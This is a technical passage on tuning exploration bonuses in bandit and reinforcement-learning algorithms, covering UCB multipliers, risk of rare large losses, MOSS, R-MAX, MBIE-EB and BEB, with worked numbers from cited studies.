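Guo and colleagues measured the asymmetry over 5,000 rounds using two Gaussian arms with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The critical multiplier is 2 × 9 = 18. The table compares the measured regret for three smaller multipliers with a rough estimate of the regret due to exploration, which assumes both averages equal their true values.

| ρ | Share of the critical value | Exploration cost (rough calculation) | Measured regret |
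|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 14 | 586 |
| 5.4 | 0.3 | 38 | 143 |
| 10.8 | 0.6 | 71 | 79 |

Exploration accounts for nearly all the regret when ρ = 10.8 but very little when ρ = 1.8. With the smaller multiplier, most of the remaining regret comes from runs in which UCB1 stops choosing the better arm, and a single bad reward can cause this. If the better arm's first reward is at least 1.64 standard deviations below its mean, which happens in about 5 percent of runs, its bonus can't make up the difference within 5,000 rounds. These runs alone add about 250 to the average regret.

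The measurement was repeated for sixteen combinations of gap and noise, with gaps from 0.25 to 2 and standard deviations from 1 to 5. In every case, halving the multiplier that was best over 5,000 rounds increased regret more than doubling it did. For UCB, the extra regret from halving was between 1.1 and 3.8 times the extra regret from doubling, with a median of 1.7. So a multiplier that is half the best value is somewhat worse than one that is double, but the dramatic losses come from much larger errors.

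### Choosing the multiplier from a small data set

The asymmetry matters when a designer must choose ρ before the game starts. A common method is to fit a simulator to earlier data, run the learner in it with several values of ρ, and choose the value that does best. Guo and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier trials, spread at random over two arms with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. With so few trials, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1.2, larger than the true gap, so the estimate can easily be 2 or 3. In a simulator with such a large gap, a learner needs little exploration, so a small ρ looks best.

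The remedy is to use many simulators. The designer draws new sets of 25 trials from the fitted simulator, fits another simulator to each set, and chooses the ρ with the best average result across them. Some of these simulators have a small gap, which makes a low ρ lead to very high regret. These cases greatly increase the average regret for low values of ρ, so the designer chooses a higher one.

In the test, the ensemble usually chose a larger ρ than the single simulator did, and average regret fell. Regret also depended less on which 25 trials the designer had, and its variance across data sets fell from 1,137 to 573. Cases in which the chosen ρ was below the best value accounted for 61 percent of the regret with the single simulator and 51 percent with the ensemble.

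They also proved that, as the game grows longer, the ensemble never leads to less exploration than the single simulator. In the limit of large data sets, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the single simulator leads to a ρ below the critical value and the ensemble to one above it. In a very long game, the best ρ in a simulator is right at that simulator's critical value, which depends on the estimated noise of the arm that looks better. That estimate is too low about half the time, however large the data set. The ensemble includes simulators in which the other arm is better, so its ρ has to be large enough for both noise estimates. The ensemble therefore helps when the estimate for the apparent winner is too low and the estimate for the other arm is too high, which happens about a quarter of the time.

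The ensemble's advantage matters most when data are scarce and has little practical value with a large data set. After 1,000 trials of each arm, the estimated variance is typically off by 4 or 5 percent. A multiplier that is 5 percent too low makes regret grow like T^0.05, which is only about 1.5 at 5,000 rounds. The tests assume that the earlier data come from the same arms the learner will face, and that the simulator has the right form, with only its parameter values uncertain.

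### Why smaller multipliers often win

Salomon and Audibert, however, got simulation results that seem to favor smaller multipliers. They compared UCB1 with different values of the multiplier ρ on problems with rewards between 0 and 1, including the pair with means 0.6 and 0.5, and estimated the regret from 100,000 simulated runs. In games of up to 10^8 rounds, values from 0.2 to just under 0.5 usually did better than the critical value of 0.5. Regret visibly grew like a power of T only at around ρ = 0.1.

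This is consistent with the theory, because the theorems describe what happens as T grows without limit, and for multipliers just below the critical value that behavior appears only at very large T. With ρ = 0.45, the worst-case regret grows like T^0.1, which is above ln T in the first few rounds and then stays below it until T reaches about 3 × 10^15. After 10^8 rounds, T^0.1 is 6.3 and ln T is 18.4. With ρ = 0.1, the power is T^0.8, which is about 2.5 million after the same number of rounds.

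In a game of fixed length, the best multiplier minimizes the sum of the regret from exploring and the regret from getting stuck. The first is roughly (ρ/Δ) ln T, while the second falls steeply as ρ rises. At the best multiplier, a small increase would add as much regret from exploring as it would remove from getting stuck. We can use the critical value to work out which kind of regret eventually grows faster, but not how large either is by round 10,000. For A and B, there is no reason to raise ρ to ½ even in an endless game, because regret is already logarithmic above about 0.29 and a larger ρ only adds exploration. A larger ρ can still be worthwhile for someone who cares more about the unluckiest runs than about the average.

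The best multiplier also depends on whether the best arm can start badly, with rewards below the second-best arm's mean. Salomon and Audibert call problems where this can happen difficult and the rest simple. In simple problems, regret always fell as they reduced the multiplier ρ. One example is a best arm that always pays 0.6, which a learner can't underrate after trying it once. Another is a best arm with rewards between 0.5 and 0.7, against an arm with rewards between 0.4 and 0.6 and a mean of 0.5. The better arm's average can't fall below 0.5, and the other arm's average will settle there, so even a greedy learner comes back to the better arm. In difficult problems, regret first fell as ρ increased and then rose again.

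Salomon and colleagues proved that when the arms have no noise, regret grows like (ρ/Δ) ln T for every positive ρ. Halving the multiplier ρ therefore halves the regret in the long run, and there is no critical value below which regret grows faster than logarithmically.

Salomon and colleagues proved that no learner can perfectly recognize simple problems and reduce its bonus accordingly. Given any consistent rule, the kind to which the Lai–Robbins bound applies, and UCB1 with a multiplier below 0.4, no learner can match the better of the two on every set of arms, even in the long run.

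The proof uses one arm that always gives a reward of 0.75 and another that always gives 0. A consistent rule has to keep trying the second arm after a few zeros, because a better arm, one that gives 1 with probability slightly above 0.75, can also start with several zeros. Such an arm gives n zeros in a row with probability about 0.25^n. A consistent rule has to reduce this probability to about 1/T, which takes at least ln T / ln 4 trials, or about 6.6 in 10,000 rounds. UCB1 with ρ = 0.2 tries the second arm only about half as many times. It does better on these two arms because it runs a risk that a consistent rule has to avoid, that of dropping a better arm after early zeros. A learner that matched the consistent rule on every problem would itself be consistent, so it could not also match UCB1's smaller number of trials here.

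A learner that knows the mean of the best arm, but not which arm it is, can avoid the dilemma by looking for the arm whose record fits that mean. In Salomon and Audibert's experiments, a rule of this kind beat UCB1 at every value of ρ in all but one simulation, and it had no parameter to tune.

A more recent comparison also favours smaller bonuses in short games. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses four arms over 200 rounds. The arms' means drift over time, and each reward contains random noise. The bonus is c times a measure of the uncertainty about the arm's current mean, and c is customarily 2. The best value was 1 when drift dominated or when drift and noise were mixed, and 0.5 when noise dominated. Because c is outside the square root, halving it is like dividing ρ by four.

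With a lot of noise, UCB did worse at every tested value of c than an algorithm that accounts for noise. A single trial of a very noisy arm reveals little about its mean, and UCB's bonus does not account for this. In the other two settings, UCB with c = 1 did about as well as the other algorithm.

### Less optimism when arms have hidden states

*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference in a different kind of bandit. In a Markovian bandit, each arm has a state that changes over time and affects its rewards. Here the learner sees the rewards but not the states. An arm may give low rewards for a while because it is in a bad state, so its average reward can be further from its long-run mean than if the rewards were independent. The bonus must therefore be larger, even though every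 reward is still between 0 and 1.

The UCB-NOM algorithm multiplies the usual kind of bonus by a constant D, which reflects how much an arm's state can matter, and adds a term for the number of times the learner has returned to the arm. The learner plays each chosen arm until its number of trials has doubled. Hira and colleagues varied δ, the allowed chance that an upper bound is too low, rather than a multiplier. They tried δ = α/t, where a larger α means a smaller bonus, and a similar form with an extra logarithm.

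The experiment had two arms and lasted 2,000 rounds, with 1,000 runs for each setting. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.3. The other switched at random between two equally likely states while the learner played it, paying 1 with probability 0.8 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. Its long-run mean was 0.4, so it was the better arm by 0.1. This arm went to the bad state whenever the learner left it, so the first reward after each return was always 0. Hira and colleagues chose this design so that a purely greedy learner would fail. Even so, regret was lowest with very large values of α, and they concluded that "under-optimism" is preferable.

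Their explanation is again that two costs add up in their regret bound. The cost of invalid upper bounds grows in proportion to α, while the cost of exploration falls with ln α. The best α is therefore of the order of (D/Δ)², ignoring constants and a factor of ln T. In this experiment (D/Δ)² is 400. With δ = 400/t, δ is greater than 1 before round 400, so it isn't a meaningful probability.

But a less optimistic version of UCB-NOM can still be very optimistic. With a gap of 0.1, the figure of 400 corresponds to D = 2. For an arm with 1,000 trials in round 2,000, the main part of the bonus is then about 0.24 with α = 1 and 0.18 with α = 400, compared with 0.12 for UCB1. Even at α = 400, the bonus is as large as UCB1's would be with a multiplier of about 4.5, and UCB-NOM also adds the term for returns to the arm. The experiment therefore shows that trimming a very large bonus helps in a short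 game, but not that a learner can safely go below the critical value.

The result also comes from a single pair of arms, and the explanation relies on an upper bound whose constants Hira and colleagues call conservative. The best α depends on the gap, so a designer who doesn't know the gap can't calculate the best α in advance.

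## UCB with a misjudged noise level, and the risk of rare large losses

The critical multiplier depends on how widely the rewards vary, which a designer may not know in advance. UCB1 assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards of arms A and B are measured in cents instead of dollars, the gap between the arms grows from 0.1 to 10 and the standard deviation of the rewards from about 0.5 to about 50, but UCB1's bonus does not change. The bonus must be proportional to the width of the range of possible rewards, so ρ must be proportional to the square of that width, and misjudging the width by a factor of 10 puts ρ off by a factor of 100.

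### Assuming too wide or too narrow a range

Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, measured the effect of such errors. They used ten arms with normally distributed rewards, moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearer end. The best arm had a mean of 0.6 and the other nine had 0.5. The normal distribution had a standard deviation of 0.5 in one version and 0.1 in the other. UCB's bonus was w√(2 ln T / N), where T is the number of rounds and w is the user's assumed width for the range. The true width was 1.2. They also rescaled all the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 10, and ran each algorithm 300 times for 100,000 rounds.

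When w was far too large, UCB chose almost at random and its regret grew linearly. In a rough calculation with w ten times too large, an arm's bonus after 10,000 trials is still 0.58, nearly six times the gap, so the best arm gets about 14 percent of the rounds, compared with 10 percent under purely random choice.

With the wide bell curve, regret was linear when w was either 10 or 100 times too small. With the narrow bell curve, a w that was 10 times too small gave lower regret than the correct w, and regret was linear only when w was 100 times too small.

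The critical multiplier explains this pattern. The correct w corresponds to ρ = 2.88, and a w 10 times too small corresponds to ρ = 0.029. If the rewards were exactly normal with the same spread, the critical value would be about 0.32 for the wide curve and 0.02 for the narrow one. The smaller w therefore puts ρ far below the critical value for the wide curve but just above it for the narrow one, where it avoids a lot of wasted exploration. If all averages equal their true values, the total loss from exploration over the whole game is about 2,060 with the correct w and about 29 with the smaller one.

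With the hundredfold error, the bonus after one trial is only 0.06. In about 6 percent of runs with the narrow curve, the best arm's first reward plus this bonus is below 0.5, where the other arms' averages settle. Because the formula contains ln T instead of ln t, the bonus of an abandoned arm never grows, and the learner doesn't return to it. A user who knows the range of the rewards but not their spread can't tell whether dividing the bonus by 10 will help or lead to linear regret.

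The learner could estimate the width from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. In the experiments, a version of UCB that did this performed about as well as UCB with the correct w, but Hadiji and Stoltz could not prove a matching guarantee for it. They did prove that if the upper end of the range is unknown, no consistent algorithm can have logarithmic regret. An arm that has given a reward of about 0.5 in each of 500 trials might still give 1,000 in one trial out of a thousand, which would make it by far the best arm. The learner can rule this out only by trying the arm much more often. An unknown lower end doesn't cause this problem, because a rare, very low reward would only give the learner another reason to avoid the arm.

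Not knowing the range also forces a trade-off between typical and worst-case regret. If an algorithm doesn't know the range and its regret never exceeds the order of √T times the width, its regret is at least of the order of √T on every problem with an inferior arm. Hadiji and Stoltz's algorithm, AHB, achieves this trade-off. It chooses arms at random, giving higher probability to those with better records, and adds some uniformly random choices. AHB had lower regret than UCB with the correct w in all their experiments, even though AHB's regret grows faster in the long run. This is probably because UCB's bonus is so large that 100,000 rounds are too few for its logarithmically growing regret to fall below AHB's.

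### Measuring the variance: UCB-V

UCB-V, the algorithm that Audibert and colleagues analysed in 2009, needs to know the range but measures the variance within it. In its usual form, the learner plays the arm with the highest value of

average + √(2V ln t / N) + 3b ln t / N,

where V is the measured variance of the arm's rewards and b is the width of the range. The formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, which gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's when the variance is small.

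If 2 percent of visitors click an advertisement, then after 1,000 showings, in round 10,000, UCB1 adds a bonus of 0.136. UCB-V adds 0.019 for the measured variance and 0.028 for the last term, about a third as much in total. If half of visitors click, UCB-V's total is 0.096, much closer to UCB1's 0.136.

The last term protects against a variance estimate that is too small by chance, such as the zero measured after a single trial. The term shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/N, but it contains the range b, and Hadiji and Stoltz point out that this makes it the real obstacle when the range is unknown. A learner that measures the variance can explore less, but it still has to know the range.

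### Rare large losses

An algorithm can have excellent average regret and still do terribly in a few runs. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2024) studied algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins limit, such as KL-UCB. They proved that for normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x for x up to a fixed share of T, so a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. The average squared regret grows almost in proportion to T, although the average regret grows like ln T.

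Nearly all of these losses start with a few bad early draws from the best arm. It takes at most about ln T unusually low rewards to keep the learner away from that arm for most of the game, and the probability of this is a power of 1/T. The learner could also lose heavily by overrating an inferior arm, but that arm would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a large share of the game, and the probability of this falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn confirmed that in runs with very large regret, the average rewards of the inferior arms are close to their true means.

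The rate 1/x leaves out factors that change more slowly than any power of x, and these can matter a lot in a short game. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two normal arms of standard deviation 1 and a bonus at the critical size, the chance that the better arm's first reward is so low that the arm is never played again is about 1 in 180,000 for a gap of 0.1 and about 1 in 17 million for a gap of 1. Both are well below 1/T, which is 1 in 10,000.

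Rewards of 0 or 1 make large losses rarer, because no reward can be below 0. For arms A and B, the chance that KL-UCB plays B more than x times falls like 1/x^1.32. The exponent approaches 1 as the gap between the arms shrinks.

An algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins limit has almost no margin for error about the noise. If KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the chance of a loss above x falls like x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance exceeds the assumed one even slightly, the bonus is below its critical size and average regret grows like a power of T. When the user underestimates the standard deviation by 10 percent, average regret grows like about T^0.19.

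Even with the right variance, rewards that depend on one another cause the same failure. When an arm's low rewards tend to follow one another, a bad start is more likely to last. Fan and Glynn give an example with two arms that succeed in 80 and 70 percent of trials, where each success pays 1. If the rewards are independent, the chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x^1.34. If instead the better arm succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, it still succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, but the exponent drops to 0.58 and regret is no longer logarithmic.

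The heavy tail remains even when the learner estimates the variance. For normal rewards with unknown variance, the chance of a loss above x is again roughly 1/x, but these losses come from a different kind of bad start, in which the best arm's first few rewards are both low and very close together. The learner then underestimates the arm's mean and variance.

More exploration makes large losses rarer. If the learner replaces ln t in KL-UCB with (1 + b) ln t, average regret rises by a factor of 1 + b, and the chance of a loss above x falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, average regret doubles, and the chance of a loss above 10x is at most about a hundredth of the chance of a loss above x. For normal rewards, this version keeps its logarithmic regret as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. Fan and Glynn proved that any algorithm with a thinner tail must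 have higher average regret.

For rewards with a standard deviation of ½, UCB1's multiplier of 2 corresponds to b = 3 and is four times the critical value. This large bonus wastes many trials on inferior arms in an average run, but it makes very large losses much rarer and keeps the logarithmic guarantee valid for variances up to four times as large.

### Knowing when the game will end

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already remarked in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (2007) that algorithms with logarithmic average regret seem less attractive once one considers the risk of much worse results. Salomon and Audibert report the three researchers' later result for UCB1, that the probability of its regret exceeding a sufficiently large multiple of ln T is at most of the order of 1/(ln T)³. For a general ρ above ½, the exponent is 2ρ − 1 instead of 3. Even with an exponent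 of 3, the bound shrinks slowly. It falls by a factor of 8 between 10,000 and 100 million rounds, because ln T only doubles.

This concerns smaller losses than Fan and Glynn's theorem does. The learner can lose a multiple of ln T just by neglecting the best arm for a number of rounds proportional to ln T. This can happen right at the start, when ln t and the bonus are still small.

UCB-H, a version of UCB for a known number of rounds T, replaces ln t in the bonus with ln T. With 10,000 rounds, this doubles the bonus in round 10 for any given number of trials. The learner explores more in the early rounds, when it would otherwise be most likely to misjudge an arm. The probability that its regret exceeds a suitable multiple of ln T is at most of order 1/T, and no algorithm can do much better, even if it knows T.

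An algorithm that isn't given T can't match UCB-H when the rewards are only known to lie between 0 and 1. Salomon and Audibert's argument is roughly as follows. At an early round n, of the order of ln T, one arm has looked best so far. If it is the best, an algorithm with logarithmic regret will have tried the others only about ln n times. But one of the others may be better and have started badly, and the probability of ln n bad rewards in a row is a power of 1/n, and therefore a power of 1/ln T. An algorithm that is told how many rounds remain could try the other arms more often, but one that isn't told can't, because it has to do well even if the game ends at round n.

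The risk falls much further if the designer gives up logarithmic regret. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) designed bonuses for learners that are allowed regret of up to about T^β on any fixed set of arms, where β is between 0 and 1. If the learner knows T, the chance of regret well above T^β falls roughly like e^(−T^β). If it doesn't, the chance of regret above x falls roughly like e^(−x^β), a weaker guarantee for all regret much smaller than T. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates.

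With β = ½, regret on an easy problem may grow like √T instead of ln T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 9 after 10,000 rounds, and 1,000 instead of 14 after a million. Someone who runs thousands of small, independent bandits would probably prefer the lower average regret. For a single clinical trial, protection against a rare large loss may justify the higher average.

### MOSS and the split between equal arms

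MOSS, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009, has a bonus designed for the worst case over all sets of arms. For K arms and a known T, the bonus is

√(max(0, ln(T / (K·N))) / N).

As in Lai's 1987 index, the logarithm shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often. The bonus reaches zero once the learner has played the arm T/K times, which is an equal share of the rounds. The table compares MOSS with UCB1 for a game of 10,000 rounds, assuming the learner has so far tried two arms equally often.

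| Trials of each arm | UCB1's bonus | MOSS's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the worst case, UCB1's regret is of the order of √(KT ln T), and MOSS's is of the order of √(KT), the best possible order. The worst case occurs when the gap is about √(K/T), which is 0.014 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Smaller gaps cause little regret even if the learner always chooses the wrong arm, and larger ones are easier to detect.

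With such a small bonus, luck has more influence on which arm the learner ends up playing. Suppose two identical arms each succeed half the time. After 1,000 trials of each, their averages typically differ by about 0.022. This is less than a fifth of UCB1's bonus but more than half of MOSS's, so MOSS gives far more of the later trials to whichever arm happens to be ahead. This causes no regret because the arms are equally good, but the split determines how many patients get each treatment and how much data there is to compare the treatments afterwards. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit Praharaj and Khamaru with a 2025 proof that a broad class of optimistic algorithms with the best worst-case regret has this problem.

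A larger bonus splits the trials more evenly. For two such arms over 10,000 rounds, a rough calculation shows that UCB1 typically deviates from an even split by about 800 trials. Doubling the bonus, by raising ρ from 2 to 8, halves the deviation to about 400, because half the difference in trials then creates the same difference in bonus to offset a lucky average.

Wang and colleagues define instability as the standard deviation, across identical runs, of the number of times the learner plays an arm, for the arm and problem where this is largest. They proved that for any algorithm whose worst-case regret is at most a sixteenth of the largest possible, worst-case regret multiplied by instability is at least T^1.5 times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of arms. With two arms, an algorithm whose worst-case regret is of the order of √T must therefore have instability of the order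 of T, so the split of plays between the arms varies from run to run by a fixed fraction of T. Reducing instability to the order of T^0.75 requires worst-case regret of at least the same order.

Chen and Lu had proved a version of this limit earlier in 2026, for a fixed number of arms and T growing without bound. They also proposed UCB-F, a form of UCB1 with adjustable exploration, which comes within a factor of ln T of the limit. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, SLE-UCB, replaces that factor with ln K. It changes the index in two ways.

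- It uses the lowest value that the arm's average plus bonus has had so far, so a lucky reward can never raise the index.
- It adds a term proportional to ln(T/N), which falls every time the learner plays the arm.

Together these ensure that an arm's index falls with every trial, so between identical arms the learner keeps choosing the one it has tried less. A single unusual reward can then shift only a limited number of later trials. The user sets the size of the added term, and a larger term splits the trials more evenly but increases regret.

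The constants in the guarantee are very large. For two arms with means between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of ½, the regret bound at the lowest setting improves on the trivial limit of 2 per round only if the game lasts about 1.5 million rounds. The theorem shows how the two quantities trade off as games get longer, but it helps little in choosing a bonus for a short trial.

### Noise and real change

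So far, noisier rewards have required a larger bonus. *Not all uncertainty is alike* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion for arms whose means drift. It distinguishes volatility, how much an arm's mean changes from round to round, from stochasticity, the random noise in each reward. Both make the learner less certain of the arm's current mean. But volatility makes a new trial more valuable because the mean may have changed since the last one, while stochasticity makes it less valuable because each reward reveals less about the mean.

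To prove the result for noise, suppose two arms have the same drift and the learner is equally uncertain about both, but one gives noisier rewards. When playing the less noisy arm, the learner could add random noise to each observation and then follow any plan available for the noisier arm. The chance to learn about the less noisy arm is therefore worth at least as much as the chance to learn about the noisier one.

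The two conclusions are compatible. A noisier arm's average is less reliable after the same number of trials, and to achieve logarithmic regret in an endless game, a learner has to resolve that doubt however long it takes. In the drifting problem, each later round counts 5 percent less than the one before. A reward 20 rounds away has only about a third of its full value, so information that takes hundreds of trials to collect comes too late to be useful.

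UCB in this setting adds a bonus of c√U, where U is the variance of the learner's belief about the arm's current mean. In the setting where noise differs most between arms, the noise variance is 9 for two arms and 900 for the other two. U is 29 for every arm before the first trial, so with c = 2 every arm starts with a bonus of 10.8. One trial of a less noisy arm cuts U by 76 percent, and the bonus drops to 6.6 in the next round, even after drift adds some uncertainty back. One trial of a noisier arm cuts U by only 3 percent. Drift adds back more than that, so the bonus rises to 11.3. Normally each trial shrinks the bonus, which corrects optimistic mistakes, but here the learner can keep returning to a noisy arm without becoming any more certain about it. Novelty bonuses in video games can similarly attract a learner to pure noise.

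The table gives the average regret over 1,000 runs for each value of c that the study tested. It also includes a greedy learner and CAUSE, an algorithm from the same study whose bonus grows with drift and, for equal uncertainty, shrinks with noise.

| Regret | Noise and drift both differ | Mainly noise differs | Mainly drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| UCB, c = 0.5 | 44 | 79 | 119 |
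| UCB, c = 1 | 41 | 82 | 105 |
| UCB, c = 2 | 47 | 100 | 139 |
| UCB, c = 3 | 59 | 120 | 182 |
| CAUSE | 39 | 74 | 103 |

When the arms differ mainly in noise, UCB with the customary c = 2 does worse than a learner that never explores. Reducing c to 0.5 recovers most of the loss, but UCB still trails CAUSE because c multiplies every arm's bonus by the same number. If the learner is equally uncertain about a clean arm and a noisy one, they get equal bonuses at any value of c, so lowering c to discourage useless trials of the noisy arm also discourages useful trials of the clean one. CAUSE gives the noisy arms about two-thirds of the clean arms' bonus at the start of the game.

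In these comparisons, the algorithms are given how much each arm drifts and how noisy it is. A learner that has to infer both can mistake one for the other, since both make rewards vary. In a further test, a version of CAUSE that could not update its noise estimate attributed nearly all the variation to drift. It explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as a version that estimated both drift and noise.

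## Exploration bonuses in multi-step problems

A bandit learner can try any arm in any round. In many other problems, the learner can try an action only if its earlier actions have brought it to the right place. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of such a problem. The learner is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each action brings a reward and moves the learner to a next state. The probabilities of rewards and next states depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

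RiverSwim, a test problem that Strehl and Littman used, has six states in a row along a river. The learner starts near the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right usually leaves the learner where it is, sometimes moves it one state to the right, and occasionally carries it back. The reward at the right end is 10,000.

### Carrying the bonus back through planning

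A learner that ran UCB1 separately in each state would do badly in RiverSwim. In the middle of the river neither action brings a reward, so the learner would choose each about equally often and the current would take it back to the left end. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, use a harder problem, a chain of N states. The learner has N steps per episode, and only the policy of going right at every step has a positive expected reward. A learner that chooses at random does this about once in 2^N episodes, or about once in a million for 20 states.

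The remedy is to treat the bonus as if it were part of the reward and then plan ahead. The learner estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its record, and computes the value of each action in each state from the equation

value = average reward + bonus + γ × (expected value of the next state),

where the value of a state is the value of its best action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The learner can solve the equation by starting with high values everywhere and applying it repeatedly until the values stop changing.

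Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and an optimistic learner gives this value to any action it has never tried. If it can collect 0.5 per step by staying where it is, staying is worth 10. An untried action ten unrewarded steps away is worth 20 × 0.95^10, or about 12, so the learner goes to try it. If the action were 14 steps away, it would be worth about 9.8 and the learner would stay. Once the learner has tried the action and found it poor, the next round of planning lowers the values of all the states along the way.

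### R-MAX and its visit threshold

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave one of the simplest algorithms of this kind and proved that it works. R-MAX starts with a model in which every action brings the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state where all rewards are also the maximum. It acts on plans made with this model. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces the fictitious entry for that action and state with the frequencies it observed.

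In the proof, if the plan is unlikely to lead to any action that has been tried too few times, the model is accurate wherever the learner is likely to go, and the learner's reward is close to the best possible. Otherwise, the learner has a good chance of gathering data it lacks. The amount of data to gather is limited, so with high probability the learner gets near-optimal average reward after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. An earlier algorithm, E3 by Kearns and Singh, had a similar guarantee but decided explicitly between exploring and exploiting. R-MAX always does what is best in its model, so it also works in games against an opponent who could prevent a planned exploration.

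The proof requires at least (4SMR/ε)³ visits for each action in each state, where S is the number of states, R is the maximum reward, ε is the permitted error, and M is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the best policy's average reward stays within ε of its long-run level. With six states, rewards up to 1, an error of 0.1 and a mixing time of 20 steps, this comes to about 110 billion visits. Strehl and Littman got the best results on RiverSwim with a threshold of 16 visits.

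The visit threshold, like a bonus, can be too low or too high. Strehl and Littman's other test problem, SixArms, has a central state with six arms. Each arm opens a different room with some probability, and the rooms that are harder to open hold larger rewards. With a low threshold, R-MAX settled on a poor policy too early. For example, an arm with a 10 percent chance of opening its room on each try has a 53 percent chance of failing six times in a row, and a learner with a threshold of 6 then plans as if the room were unreachable. With a high threshold, R-MAX wasted many trials on clearly inferior arms, because it has to try an action the full number of times before it uses any of the results.

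### MBIE, MBIE-EB and what their guarantee promises

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) extends interval estimation to MDPs, so optimism falls gradually with each trial. For each action in each state, the learner computes one confidence interval for the mean reward and another for the whole list of transition probabilities. It then plans with the most favourable MDP that fits these intervals. To find this MDP, the learner moves as much probability as the interval allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

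With six states and a 95 percent interval, the permitted shift is about 0.19 after 100 trials of an action, so the learner plans as if the action led to the most valuable state 19 percent of the time, even if it has never done so. After 10,000 trials, the figure is still 1.9 percent.

MBIE-EB, where EB stands for exploration bonus, replaces both intervals with a single bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. Strehl and Littman suspected that it would learn slightly more slowly than MBIE but need less computation. They proved that both algorithms are "probably approximately correct" in MDPs (PAC-MDP). This means that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy has a value within ε of the optimum on all but a limited number of steps, and that this limit is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in 1/ε, 1/δ and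 1/(1 − γ).

The guarantee doesn't limit when the bad steps occur, because a learner may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the problem and will then have to learn about it. It also compares the learner with the best policy from its current state, so a learner whose first move traps it in a poor region isn't penalized for the rewards it can no longer reach. The learner may also keep losing up to ε forever, so the guarantee does not imply logarithmic regret.

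For S states and K actions, Strehl and Littman's limit is of the order of S²K / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps. Take RiverSwim with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1 (a twentieth of the highest possible value). The limit is then about 4.6 billion steps before constants and logarithms, while their experiments lasted 5,000 steps.

The bonus required by the proof is similarly oversized. The proof uses

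β = √(ln(2SKm/δ) / 2) / (1 − γ),

where m is the largest number of trials of each action that the learner takes into account. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 54, so the bonus exceeds the largest possible reward until the learner has tried an action about 2,900 times. After a broad search, Strehl and Littman used a β of 0.4 for RiverSwim and 0.8 for SixArms, with rewards on the same scale. All the algorithms they tested did well on RiverSwim with their best settings. On SixArms, MBIE and MBIE-EB soon ruled out the poor arms and behaved almost optimally.

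### Bonuses that shrink faster

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) presents BEB, an algorithm whose bonus shrinks faster than MBIE-EB's. The bonus is β/(1 + n), where n counts the times the learner has tried an action, including any imaginary trials that represent its prior beliefs. The learner needs about twice as many trials to halve this bonus, but four times as many to halve MBIE-EB's.

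The faster rate comes from using a different standard of success, the optimal Bayesian policy. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over possible MDPs and updates it with each observation. Its optimal policy maximizes expected reward over the next H steps, including the reward that comes from learning more. Computing this policy is usually intractable, but Kolter and Ng bounded the value of learning. After n trials, one more observation changes the estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the value of learning from it also shrinks at that rate. The error in the estimates shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n.

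With β = 2H², BEB is within ε of the optimal Bayesian policy at all but about SKH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithms. The usual bound for PAC-MDP algorithms, S²KH⁶/ε³, is larger, but those algorithms have to come close to the best policy for the true MDP. A Bayesian learner doesn't need to find that policy if searching for it would lose more reward than it could gain back within H steps.

Kolter and Ng also proved that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus is at most β/n^p with a fixed β and p greater than ½. Their counterexample is a bandit with two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾, and the other always gives a known reward slightly below ¾. After n trials, the uncertain arm's average has a standard error of 0.43/√n, and there is about a 15 percent chance that the average is more than one standard error too low. The bonus shrinks faster than the standard error, so after enough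 trials it is too small to make up for such a shortfall. The learner then switches to the known arm and never switches back, because the uncertain arm's bonus doesn't grow with time.

For a bonus of β/n, this failure can happen after about 21β² trials if the gap is around 0.047/β. That is 21 trials and a gap of 0.047 for β = 1, or about 110,000 trials and a gap of 0.00065 for β = 72. A larger β makes the failure less serious but can't prevent it for every pair of arms. With a bonus of β/√n, which shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, raising β can make the chance of failure over a given number of trials as small as desired.

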